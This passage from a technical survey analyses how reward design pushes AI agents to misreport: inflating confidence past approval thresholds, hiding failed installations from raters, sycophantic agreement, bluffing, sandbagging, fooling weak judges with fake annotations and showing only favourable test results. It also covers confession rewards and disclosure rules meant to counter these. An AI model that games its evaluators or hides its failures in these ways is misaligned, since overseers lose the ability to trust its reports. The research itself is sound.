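The raised threshold produces correct decisions from false reports. By the revelation principle, a truthful scheme could produce the same decisions. The overseer would approve every report from 70% up and score any report between 70% and 90% as if it were 90%. The agent would have no reason to exaggerate, but also no reason to distinguish between 75% and 85%. Lovén and colleagues exclude such schemes by assuming that the overseer chooses only the approval rule and doesn't change the scoring rule.

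### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

The trilemma in the title of Lovén and colleagues' paper is a conflict between three goals. They call an agent fully helpful if it always chooses the action with the highest task reward, calibrated if it always reports that action's true chance of success, and autonomous if the overseer approves everything it proposes. Suppose the best way to repair a program is a rewrite with a 60% chance of working, and the overseer's approval threshold is 80%. A helpful and calibrated agent proposes the rewrite and reports 60%, so the overseer refuses and the agent isn't autonomous. No agent can fully achieve all three goals if the best action for some tasks has a chance of success below the threshold.

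An agent can still achieve any two. It can report 60% and wait for permission, or claim 80% and go ahead. If there is a smaller patch with a 95% chance of working, it can also give up some helpfulness by choosing that patch and truthfully reporting 95%.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. A threshold is meant to stop some work, and it will stop a truthful agent whose best plan is too risky. The proof does not assume that the agent wants approval. Comparing the bonus with the penalty for exaggeration is more informative, because it shows when the reward favours lying and by how much.

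The result also depends on a strict definition of calibration, under which every report must equal the task's true chance of success. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 95% chance of success and the other half 75%. If the agent reports 85% for all of them, every report clears a threshold of 80%. Its calibration error is still zero, so a developer who checks only that error would miss the misreporting.

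Overseers can look for exaggeration by comparing stated confidence with the rate of success, but small exaggerations take many tasks to detect. Under Lovén and colleagues' bound, about 600 finished tasks are enough to detect an exaggeration of ten percentage points with at most a 5% risk of either a false alarm or a miss. Halving the exaggeration to five points quadruples the number of tasks, to about 2,400. No test can avoid this growth for reports well away from 0 and 100%. False claims of certainty are easier to detect. If an agent calls its work certain to succeed and it succeeds 90% of the time, 29 tasks give a better than 95% chance of at least one failure.

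Training may not find the exaggerated report even where it would score higher. If the bonus rises steadily with reported confidence, each small increase raises the reward, so training that improves the policy step by step will tend to find the exaggeration. If the bonus starts at a threshold of 70%, an agent that believes 55% loses a little by reporting 60% and gains nothing until it reports 70%. Lovén and colleagues note that a gradual search starting from the truthful report can stay there. They prove that training under the Brier score pushes reports upwards for one class of policies, whose reports vary randomly and symmetrically around an average and so sometimes land above the threshold.

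### An experiment with selected answers

Lovén and colleagues tested these predictions by selecting among a model's answers, without training it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and programming, and sampled 32 answers to each question in each of five batches. They measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to each token in the answer. They then chose the answer with the highest reward, which combined the Brier score with a bonus for confidence above a threshold. They varied the number of answers to choose from, the size of the bonus and the threshold, which together with the five batches gave 540 configurations.

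Without a bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the average squared error compared with taking a single answer. The largest bonus, four times the weight of the Brier score, made the error 41% higher than without one. It also made the confidence of the chosen answers cluster just above the threshold. When the threshold was 70%, 66% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 70% and 80% on questions that the model answered correctly less than 70% of the time. The share was 19% both without selection and when the program picked answers at random. Gemma 2 and Yi, two other open-weight models with 9 billion parameters each, showed the same overall pattern.

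Another result is weaker evidence for the theory. The model exaggerated far more on questions below the threshold than on the others, but this was just as true when the program picked at random, because the model is generally overconfident on hard questions.

The main findings were also close to guaranteed. If a formula rewards crossing a threshold, the answers it ranks highest will tend to be past that threshold. The program had access to which answers were correct, and the model did not set the confidence figure, so the experiment involved no misreported beliefs. Lovén and colleagues had first asked the model to state its confidence, but 93% of the chosen answers then gave it as 100%, which left too little variation to study. The experiment confirms which reports score highest among answers that a model already produces, but Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training leads a model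 to make those reports.

### Two ways out

Lovén and colleagues propose two arrangements that preserve helpfulness and calibration but give up some autonomy. In the first, the agent commits in advance to handing every task below the threshold to a competent delegate, such as a human expert, so the work still gets done. But the reward still favours exaggeration, so someone has to enforce the commitment. Lovén and colleagues assume that enforcement works, a strong assumption given how many tasks it takes to detect a small exaggeration.

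The second arrangement splits the agent into a part that chooses the action and a critic that reports the chance of success. Developers train the critic on the Brier score alone, so it gains nothing from approval and its best report is its true belief. The critic needs as much information about the chance of success as the part that acts, and the tasks it stops remain undone. A critic whose estimates are typically off by five percentage points loses only about 0.0025 on the Brier score, but it will wrongly pass many tasks just below the threshold.

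### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related scheme in which the same model gives an answer and then reports on it. After its main answer, the model receives an instruction to write a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met them, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a programming test therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

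Rewarding the answer and honesty separately removes the penalty for admitting to cheating. Suppose a cheating answer earns 1 point if the model stays silent and 0.2 if it admits the cheating, and honesty earns a bonus of 0.5. With a single combined reward, silence earns 1 and an admission earns 0.7. With separate rewards, the admission no longer reduces the 1 point for the answer, so the model earns 1.5 by admitting the cheating.

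OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over the tests, the probability that the model misbehaved and then did not confess was 4.4%. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, where the model's report was honest but incorrect, for instance because it hadn't noticed its mistake.

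In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to reward both the model's main answers and its confessions. One task asked for a letter in which sentences of 12 and 18 words alternate. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers as training went on. Yet the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

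### What still depends on the judge

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty can earn a higher reward even when the model could fool the judge. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, it does best to cheat. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission earns more if the judge accepts it more than half the time. Barak and colleagues expect that to be common, because a model that cheated can show exactly how it did so, and a judge can check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults.

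The misreporting gain for a confession is the chance that the judge accepts a denial minus the chance that it accepts an admission, or zero if that difference is negative. In the word-count task, admissions have a clear advantage because once the model points to a sentence of the wrong length, the judge only has to count the words. Denials may have the advantage when the misconduct is subtle. If the judge detects a false denial 2% of the time and fails to understand a true but complicated admission 10% of the time, the denial earns 0.98 on average and the admission earns 0.90.

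OpenAI's judge doesn't require ground truth about what the model did, so developers can train confessions on ordinary tasks as well as on specially built tests. But the reward then measures the judge's assessment of the confession's honesty, so the flaws described above can return. A model that can predict which denials the judge will accept can confess only when it expects a denial to be rejected. A judge that gives extra credit for long lists of faults rewards confessing to trivial or imaginary ones.

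Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misbehaviour and admit that it broke an instruction. The trained model appeared to do worse only on a test for sandbagging (deliberately poor performance), in which the model learns that developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. In most of the missed cases, which were borderline, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it wanted to stay below the limit. A reward that relies on a judge would be expected to work least well on motives, because they are harder to check than wrong answers.

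The separation is also incomplete because OpenAI gives each output its own reward but uses both rewards to train the same model, so training on confessions could still affect the main answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method that prevents this by putting the honest reporter into an adapter, a small set of additional weights that developers switch off while the model writes its main answer.

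Keeping the rewards separate can protect admissions from another effect of training. In a common method, a model attempts the same problem several times, and training then makes all the text in the below-average attempts less likely. Since models admit failure mostly in failed attempts, this penalizes the admissions too. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found this effect in all 517 relevant groups of attempts that they examined. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, exempting the admissions from the penalty raised the share of failures that models admitted by 19 percentage points on average.

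Feng and colleagues' main experiments used a reward that depended only on whether a small model solved an arithmetic puzzle. Such a reward has a misreporting gain of zero, because hiding a failure doesn't increase the reward, but it doesn't favour honesty either. Across 20 training runs with the same method, the model solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles and admitted 26% to 90% of its failures. Rewarding admissions directly can raise the share of failures admitted, but the reward has to start early enough. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with programming tasks, it could not bring admissions back once the model had stopped producing them, because training can only strengthen behaviour that still occurs.

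## Why do pairwise human preferences fail the test?

For most open-ended requests, there is no outcome to score the answer against, so developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The strictly proper score in this method applies only to the reward model's predictions of those choices. The policy gets a higher reward when raters prefer its answer, whether or not the answer is truthful.

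### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores mean an even split. With a lead of 1 point, A wins 73% of comparisons, and with a lead of 2 points it wins 88%. The formula also works backwards. If A wins a share P of comparisons, then

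r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P)).

Developers fit a reward model by adjusting it to raise the logarithm of the probability that its scores give to each rater's recorded choice. This is the logarithmic score applied to forecasts of raters' choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fitting loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the raters' true choice probabilities and the model's. This divergence is the expected logarithmic score that a forecaster loses by reporting the wrong probabilities. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so the reward model does best when it predicts raters accurately. If no scores fit the choices exactly, for instance because raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the best fit is the set of scores with the smallest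 average divergence.

The policy's reward is the score itself, which rises with the chance that raters choose its answer. The policy is like a weather presenter whose salary depends on audience ratings. Even if a pollster measures those ratings honestly and accurately, that gives the presenter no reason to forecast accurately.

### When raters see everything that matters to them

Pairwise comparisons can reveal a lot about raters' real values if the raters see everything they care about and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with those values as the scores. Skalse and others proved in 2023 that the choice probabilities then determine the value of every possible course of events, up to a constant that is the same for all of them. As Lang and colleagues explain, inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives the difference in value between any two courses of events, and the shared constant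 doesn't affect which policy is best. With enough data, the best policy under the learned reward is therefore also the best by the raters' own values, so hiding errors earns no extra reward if the raters dislike hidden errors.

This guarantee concerns what raters value, so raters who enjoy flattery will still produce a reward that encourages it. The guarantee also assumes that raters choose sincerely. If they misstate their preferences to steer the model, the trainer has a different problem and needs an incentive-compatible scheme for the raters.

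The number of answers compared at once also matters. In *RLHF and IIA* (2024), Xu, Dong and colleagues compared short answers from GPT-3.5 with more informative ones from GPT-4. When raters mostly preferred the informative answers, a reward model trained on pairs ranked them correctly, but one trained on groups of one short and three informative answers ranked the short ones higher. If 70% of raters want an informative answer and split their votes evenly among three, each gets about 23%, and the short answer wins with 30%. The Bradley–Terry model, extended to groups, then gives the short answer a higher score. A single bluff could beat several honest hedges in the same way, although comparing answers two at a time avoids this problem.

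### A bluff against a hedge

Suppose a policy believes that its answer has a 40% chance of being right. It can bluff by stating the answer as a certain fact, or it can hedge by admitting its doubt. A rater compares the two. With probability c, the rater checks the answer, then chooses the bluff if it is right and the hedge if it is wrong. Otherwise the rater goes by impression and chooses the bluff 80% of the time. The bluff wins with probability

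0.4c + 0.8(1 − c) = 0.8 − 0.4c.

If raters check 30% of answers, the bluff wins 68% of comparisons. The hedge wins most comparisons only if raters check more than 75% of answers. That threshold falls to 50% if the bluffed answer has a 20% chance of being right, and to 37.5% if the policy knows it is false. At a checking rate of 30%, even a known falsehood wins 56% of comparisons.

Even if raters checked every answer, the reward would not be proper. An answer stated with certainty would win whenever it was right, so a policy would gain by bluffing whenever its confidence in the answer was above 50%. An exam that deducts one point for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

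If the reward model can't distinguish correct confident answers from incorrect ones, it scores the bluff ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75 points higher than the honest answer. That difference is the misreporting gain if the policy can give only these two answers.

### How training enlarges a preference

The policy with the highest reward in this example bluffs every time, although almost a third of the raters' choices went against it. Developers usually hold training back by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the policy that is best after this penalty. Its probability of giving an answer is proportional to

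(starting probability) × e^(βr),

where β is the strength of the optimization, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the example, training multiplies the odds of a bluff by 2.125 raised to the power β.

| Strength β | Share of bluffs, starting from 10% | Share of bluffs, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 19% | 68% |
| 2 | 33% | 82% |
| 5 | 83% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 99.9% |

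A policy that starts out bluffing half the time ends up bluffing 68% of the time at a strength of 1, which matches the raters' figure, and well over 68% at higher strengths. A policy that never bluffs at the start would still never bluff afterwards.

When answers vary in quality, a majority of raters doesn't determine which way training moves the policy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare answers that agree with the user against one that corrects the belief. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time. The other tenth are crude and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, yet its average score is 0.09 points below the correction's because the crude answers score very badly. Very light optimization therefore reduces agreement slightly. At an optimization strength of 1, agreement increases because training favors the appealing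 agreeing answers over the crude ones.

Shapira and colleagues also measured real reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those questions as the number of responses grew, and reduced it on the rest. The reward therefore usually favoured correction, but its failures were systematic enough that optimizing for it could increase agreement with users' mistakes.

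Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the bluffing example, the equivalent penalty would be 0.75 points for a bluff. To apply the penalty, the developer has to know which beliefs are false and needs a program that reliably detects agreement with them. Shapira and colleagues also warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

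### Rating a log instead of the work

Lang and colleagues study raters who know they see only part of what happened. They describe such a rater with a belief matrix, a table with a row for each log the rater might see and a column for each possible course of events. Each entry is the probability the rater gives to that course of events after seeing that log. The apparent value of some work is the average of the true values of the possible courses of events, weighted by the probabilities in the row for its log. Raters compare apparent values, so the reward model learns these values.

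In the CUDA example, Lang and colleagues assign a value of 1 to installing the drivers and stopping, 11 to installing both packages, and −4 to installing the drivers and then failing visibly. Hiding the failure costs a further amount r. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater gives a probability h to a hidden failure and 1 − h to the agent having stopped, so the apparent value is

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

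This is higher than −4, the value of a visible failure, whenever h is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, showing an error earns more than hiding it only if the rater is more than 83% sure that the agent hid one. The table gives average values for r = 1.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, h = 50% | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, h = 90% |
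|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation has an even chance of working, the best policy is to try it and show any errors, but hiding them looks one point better to the rater. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which they define without reference to intent, because compared with the truly best policy, the agent increases both the rater's average overestimate and the apparent value.

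When success is unlikely, the agent should stop. But a suspicious rater reads the short log as a probable cover-up, so the reward favours an attempt that will probably fail but whose failure would be visible. This is overjustification, in which the agent reduces the rater's average underestimate at the expense of true value. A more trusting rater would not help. Trying and hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success earns more.

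Lang and colleagues' main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same log. It compares a policy with the highest true value to one with the highest apparent value. If neither policy is best by the other standard, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In the proof, a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. This difference is larger for the second policy, which has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so its overestimate must be higher than the first policy's or its underestimate must be lower. The theorem also covers direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

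A second example involves NumPy, a Python package whose installer is silent when it succeeds. The agent can skip the installation, run it normally, or turn on a verbose log that reports success but annoys the rater. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of working and a verbose success log loses 1 point. The average true values are 3 for a normal installation, 2.5 for a verbose one and 1 for skipping it. If the rater believes a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, skipping has the highest apparent value. Below 30%, the verbose installation does. (In general, the threshold is (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, where p is the chance of success and r is the number of points lost.) The normal installation never has the highest apparent value, because skipping produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible error.

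The verbose log is wasteful but truthful, so below the threshold the misreporting gain is zero, as it was with the length bonus.

The raters in these examples have fixed beliefs, whatever policy the agent follows. A perfect reasoner who knew the policy exactly would estimate its value correctly on average, so the agent would gain nothing by making its behavior look better than it is. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic.

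### Modelling the rater's view

If developers knew the belief matrix, they could look for true values that explain the raters' choices given those beliefs. This works unless several sets of values explain the choices equally well. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely and success is truly worth 11 to them in both. They would make the same choices if success were worth 111 with the messages off and −89 with them on, because the average is still 11. A policy trained on this second set of values would always turn the messages off.

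The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. The value of skipping the installation is a sum of rewards for individual steps. Other logs determine that sum, and the rater can interpret those logs with certainty. The value of a silent success then follows from the average.

Lang and colleagues tried the approach on four versions of these examples with a simulated rater. Ordinary training chose a suboptimal policy in all four. Modelling the rater's beliefs corrected every case except the CUDA one with a 50% chance of success. One of the three corrected cases was also ambiguous, and they attribute its correction to luck. They prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

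Real raters do not assign a probability to every possible history of a computer, so nobody could write down their full belief matrix. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing in some expensive evaluations with full access, or letting raters question the policy about what they cannot see, which would help only if the policy answered truthfully.

### What raters and reward models prefer

A rater can see an entire answer and still lack the time or knowledge to check it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the effects of this in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its models. Agreement with the user's views was one of the most consistent predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful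 answers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, since each false answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Some forms of sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user, increased during training, while using the same reward model to choose among ordinary answers reduced others.

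Agreement is often the right response, so counting all of it as sycophancy exaggerates the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

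| Data | Raters | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Where they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These preferences are weak, and many were for agreement with valid claims. But if two answers differed only in agreeableness, a 59% preference would raise a policy's chance of giving the more agreeable one from 50% to about 85% at an optimization strength of 5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that a reward model could learn to reward agreement with valid claims and then reward agreement with invalid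 ones too.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions favour agreement more than other raters do, because they share the misconceptions in those questions. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the question. The type of agreement also matters. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), which covered 1,404 requests for personal advice, preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

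Replacing human raters with AI models can make the bias worse. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models acting as judges favoured sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models in the same tests favoured them about as often as people did.

The evidence on hedging is more uniform. A reward model examined in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones, so they were biased against expressed doubt rather than in favour of expressed certainty. That bias is enough to reward bluffing, because a model can hide its doubt just by leaving out the hedge.

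*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) found the same bias in five more reward models, including some of the best available. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the right answer began with the hedge, their accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

Collecting more opinions doesn't necessarily remove such biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may make the same mistakes, so checking whether they agree will not reveal those mistakes. Fein and colleagues tried to correct the reward models directly by removing a pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct answers. This greatly reduced the bias against hedging. The same simple correction did not fix sycophancy, probably because sycophancy depends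 more on context. The same words of agreement can be right for one user and wrong for another.

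## What can be gained by choosing which evidence to show?

An agent can also mislead an evaluator without making a false statement. For example, a coding agent that has run twenty tests can report only the fifteen that passed. The persuasion gain is the extra expected reward an agent gets by choosing which true evidence to show instead of showing all of it. An agent that cannot falsify its results may have a misreporting gain of zero and still have a large persuasion gain.

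### A test suite that suits the agent

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who controls what a receiver learns. Before learning the state of the world, the sender commits to a signalling scheme, which sets the probability of each signal in each state. The receiver knows the scheme, sees the signal, updates their belief by Bayes' rule and chooses the action that is best for them. In the original example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation and a judge decides whether to convict, but the same numbers also work for a code review.

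A coding agent writes programs, 30% of which are correct, and a reviewer approves any program that is at least 50% likely to be correct. The agent earns 1 point per approval. It chooses a test suite in advance, and the reviewer sees both the suite and the results. With no tests, the reviewer rejects everything. With a thorough suite, the reviewer approves the correct 30%.

The agent can do better with a weaker suite that every correct program passes, along with three in seven of the faulty ones. Out of 100 programs, 30 correct ones and 30 faulty ones pass. A program that passes is then exactly 50% likely to be correct, so the reviewer approves all 60. The persuasion gain is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 points per program. (Kamenica and Gentzkow measure the gain against showing nothing, which would make it 0.6.)

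The reviewer knows that half of the approved programs are faulty, so they haven't been fooled. But only 70% of their decisions are right, the same as if they had rejected every program untested, so all the benefit of the testing goes to the agent.

### The envelope over the reward

The receiver's beliefs must average to their starting belief, the prior. In the example, 60% of programs leave the reviewer at 50% and the other 40% leave them at zero, which averages to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that any set of beliefs that averages to the prior can result from some signalling scheme, so the sender only has to find the set with the highest average reward.

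We can find the best possible average reward from a graph of the reward against the reviewer's belief. In the code review, the reward is 0 below a belief of 50% and 1 from 50% up. A scheme that leads to two beliefs earns an average on the straight line between their points. The best possible average is therefore the height, at the prior, of the graph's concave envelope, the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of zero to 1 at a belief of 50%, then stays flat, so its height at the prior of 30% is 0.6.

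Showing everything leaves the reviewer certain one way or the other, so its average reward lies on the straight line between the two ends of the graph. This gives

persuasion gain = (height of the envelope at the prior) − (height of the end-to-end line at the prior).

The gain is zero if the reward never rises above the end-to-end line. If the reward is above the line at even one belief, the gain is positive for every prior except certainty, because the agent can mix that belief with certainty in one direction or the other.

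### Rewards with no persuasion gain

When the evaluator knows the policy and the reward is linear in the evaluator's belief, the average reward depends only on the average belief, which always equals the prior. The persuasion gain is then zero, but the agent has no reason to show anything. If the reward's graph curves upwards, as the square of the belief does, it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. The persuasion gain is again zero, and full disclosure is the best policy. If the graph curves the other way, as the square root does, hiding everything is best. With a square-root reward and a prior of 30%, the agent earns 0.55 by hiding everything and an average of 0.30 by showing everything.

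An approval threshold lets the agent gain by choosing which evidence to show, because the reward jumps once the reviewer's confidence reaches the threshold, before the reviewer is certain. Raising the threshold reduces this gain. In the code review, the agent can win approval for 60% of programs when the threshold is 50%, 40% when it is 75% and 33% when it is 90%.

A reviewer could also draw the threshold at random between 50% and 100% after the agent has chosen its tests. A program with a 50% chance of being correct is then almost never approved, one with a 75% chance is approved half the time, and one that is certainly correct is always approved. The weak suite now earns the agent nothing, while the thorough suite still earns it 0.3. The reviewer would sometimes have to reject a program that is probably correct, but this never happens when the agent shows everything.

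If someone later finds out whether each program works, the designer can reward the agent with the reviewer's Brier score. Under any strictly proper score, the expected score is a convex function of the reviewer's belief, so the agent does best on average by showing all the evidence. The average score is −0.21 with no tests, −0.15 with the weak suite and 0 with the thorough one.

### Evaluators who take evidence at face value

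A linear reward protects a reviewer from selective evidence only if the reviewer allows for the selection. Suppose a correct program passes any given test 80% of the time and a faulty one 40% of the time. Each pass then doubles the odds that the program is correct, and each failure divides them by three. The reviewer starts with a 30% belief that the program is correct, and the agent's reward equals the reviewer's final belief. If the agent runs two tests and shows only the passes, a reviewer who assumes that it ran no others ends up with an average belief of 47%. If it runs five, the average is 69%. A reviewer who knew that the agent had run five tests would count every missing result as a failure, and the average would return to 30%.

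Rewarding the agent with the reviewer's Brier score also helps here. The score is applied to the reviewer's belief instead of the agent's report, so the agent does best by making that belief match its own.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models on a nearly linear reward of this kind, using records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor and was supposed to argue from a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and stated a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

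A stubborn juror started at 10%, and a prosecutor with 4 billion parameters raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards. A juror with an accurate starting belief and a full understanding of the prosecutor's policy would have ended, on average, where it began. Some of the movement may have been reasonable, because the experimenters assigned the 10% rather than estimating it from the trials. But the number of claims the prosecutor invented also rose, from about one per trial to more than six, and those claims could not have helped the juror learn about the case.

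Misrepresentation, pressure to change one's belief and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final probability. Logical argument was also associated with success, so the reward favored both honest and dishonest persuasion. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether the invented claims were true, the later versions accepted more of them as real evidence. Some of the false claims were therefore mistakes that the model believed rather than lies.

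### Claims that nobody can verify

The code-reviewing example works only if the agent is committed to its test suite. Once the reviewer approves whatever passes, the agent would gain if every faulty program passed too. It would therefore weaken the suite further if it could do so secretly, and a reviewer who understood this would stop trusting the results.

An agent that can neither commit nor prove anything is limited to cheap talk, messages that it can send without penalty and that the receiver cannot check. In the code review, the agent would call every program correct, so the reviewer would ignore it and reject every program. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that some information gets through if the two sides' interests partly overlap. In their standard example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action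 equal to that number, and the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed bias b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one it wants.

For any positive bias, an equilibrium can reveal only which of several intervals contains the number. Each interval is longer than the one before by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, which meet at 0.26. The receiver responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender whose number is exactly 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason to prefer either message. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows no communication.

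In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play this game over 39,569 calls. Each model was given the number, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent a short message. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias instead of using intervals, whether the instructions stressed honesty or payoff. At a bias of 0.12, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as those in the most informative equilibrium.

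These messages are false if read as reports of the number, but a receiver who has learned the pattern can subtract the bias and recover the true number. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages with a statistical receiver that did this, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. If the receiver instead believed the stated number, the same exaggeration would produce exactly the action the sender wants, except near the top of the scale.

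Lack of ability doesn't fully explain why the models failed to use intervals. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, while the other four almost never did. Following the hint usually lowered the models' payoffs, because the receiver had adapted to the sender instead of playing the equilibrium. The experiment therefore doesn't show what these models would do if being vague raised their payoffs.

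### When silence counts as bad news

The outcome is different when the agent can withhold evidence but not fake it, because the reviewer can draw conclusions from its silence. Suppose a program's pass rate is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the agent's reward is the reviewer's estimate of it. If agents never showed their results, the reviewer would estimate 50%, so agents with 75% or 100% would gain by showing theirs. Silence would then suggest an average of 25%, so an agent with 50% would also gain by showing its results, and then so would an agent with 25%. Only an agent with a pass rate of zero would gain nothing, so the reviewer can infer a rate of zero from silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this result, called unravelling, in 1981.

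Commitment, proof and trust lead to very different results in the code review:

| What the agent can do | Programs approved | Reviewer's decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weak test suite | 60% | 70% |
| Make claims that nobody can verify, to a reviewer who knows its policy | 0% | 70% |
| Show or withhold genuine results of thorough tests | 30% | 100% |
| Make claims that nobody can verify, to a reviewer who believes them | 100% | 30% |

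*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains that unravelling is complete when disclosure is free and the receiver knows that the sender has evidence. If the receiver doubts that the evidence exists, agents with poor results can benefit from silence. In the example, if a crash leaves the agent without results half the time, silence suggests an average pass rate of about 39%, so agents with 0% or 25% do better to stay silent and be mistaken for agents whose tests crashed. The silent installation log in Lang and colleagues' example is similarly ambiguous. A designer can remove the ambiguity with an automatic record of every test run, even if the record omits the results.

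Disclosure costs rule out unravelling only if they are large. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains possible unless some senders would rather be taken for the worst case than bear the cost. In the example, an agent with a 25% pass rate gets 10 points if it discloses at a cost of 15 points, which is better than the zero it would get for staying silent if the reviewer assumed the worst. But if the reviewer expects agents with pass rates of 0% and 25% to stay silent, silence earns 12.5 points and both stay silent. The same cost allows either outcome, depending on which agents the reviewer expects to stay silent. At a cost of 30 points, only partial disclosure is possible.

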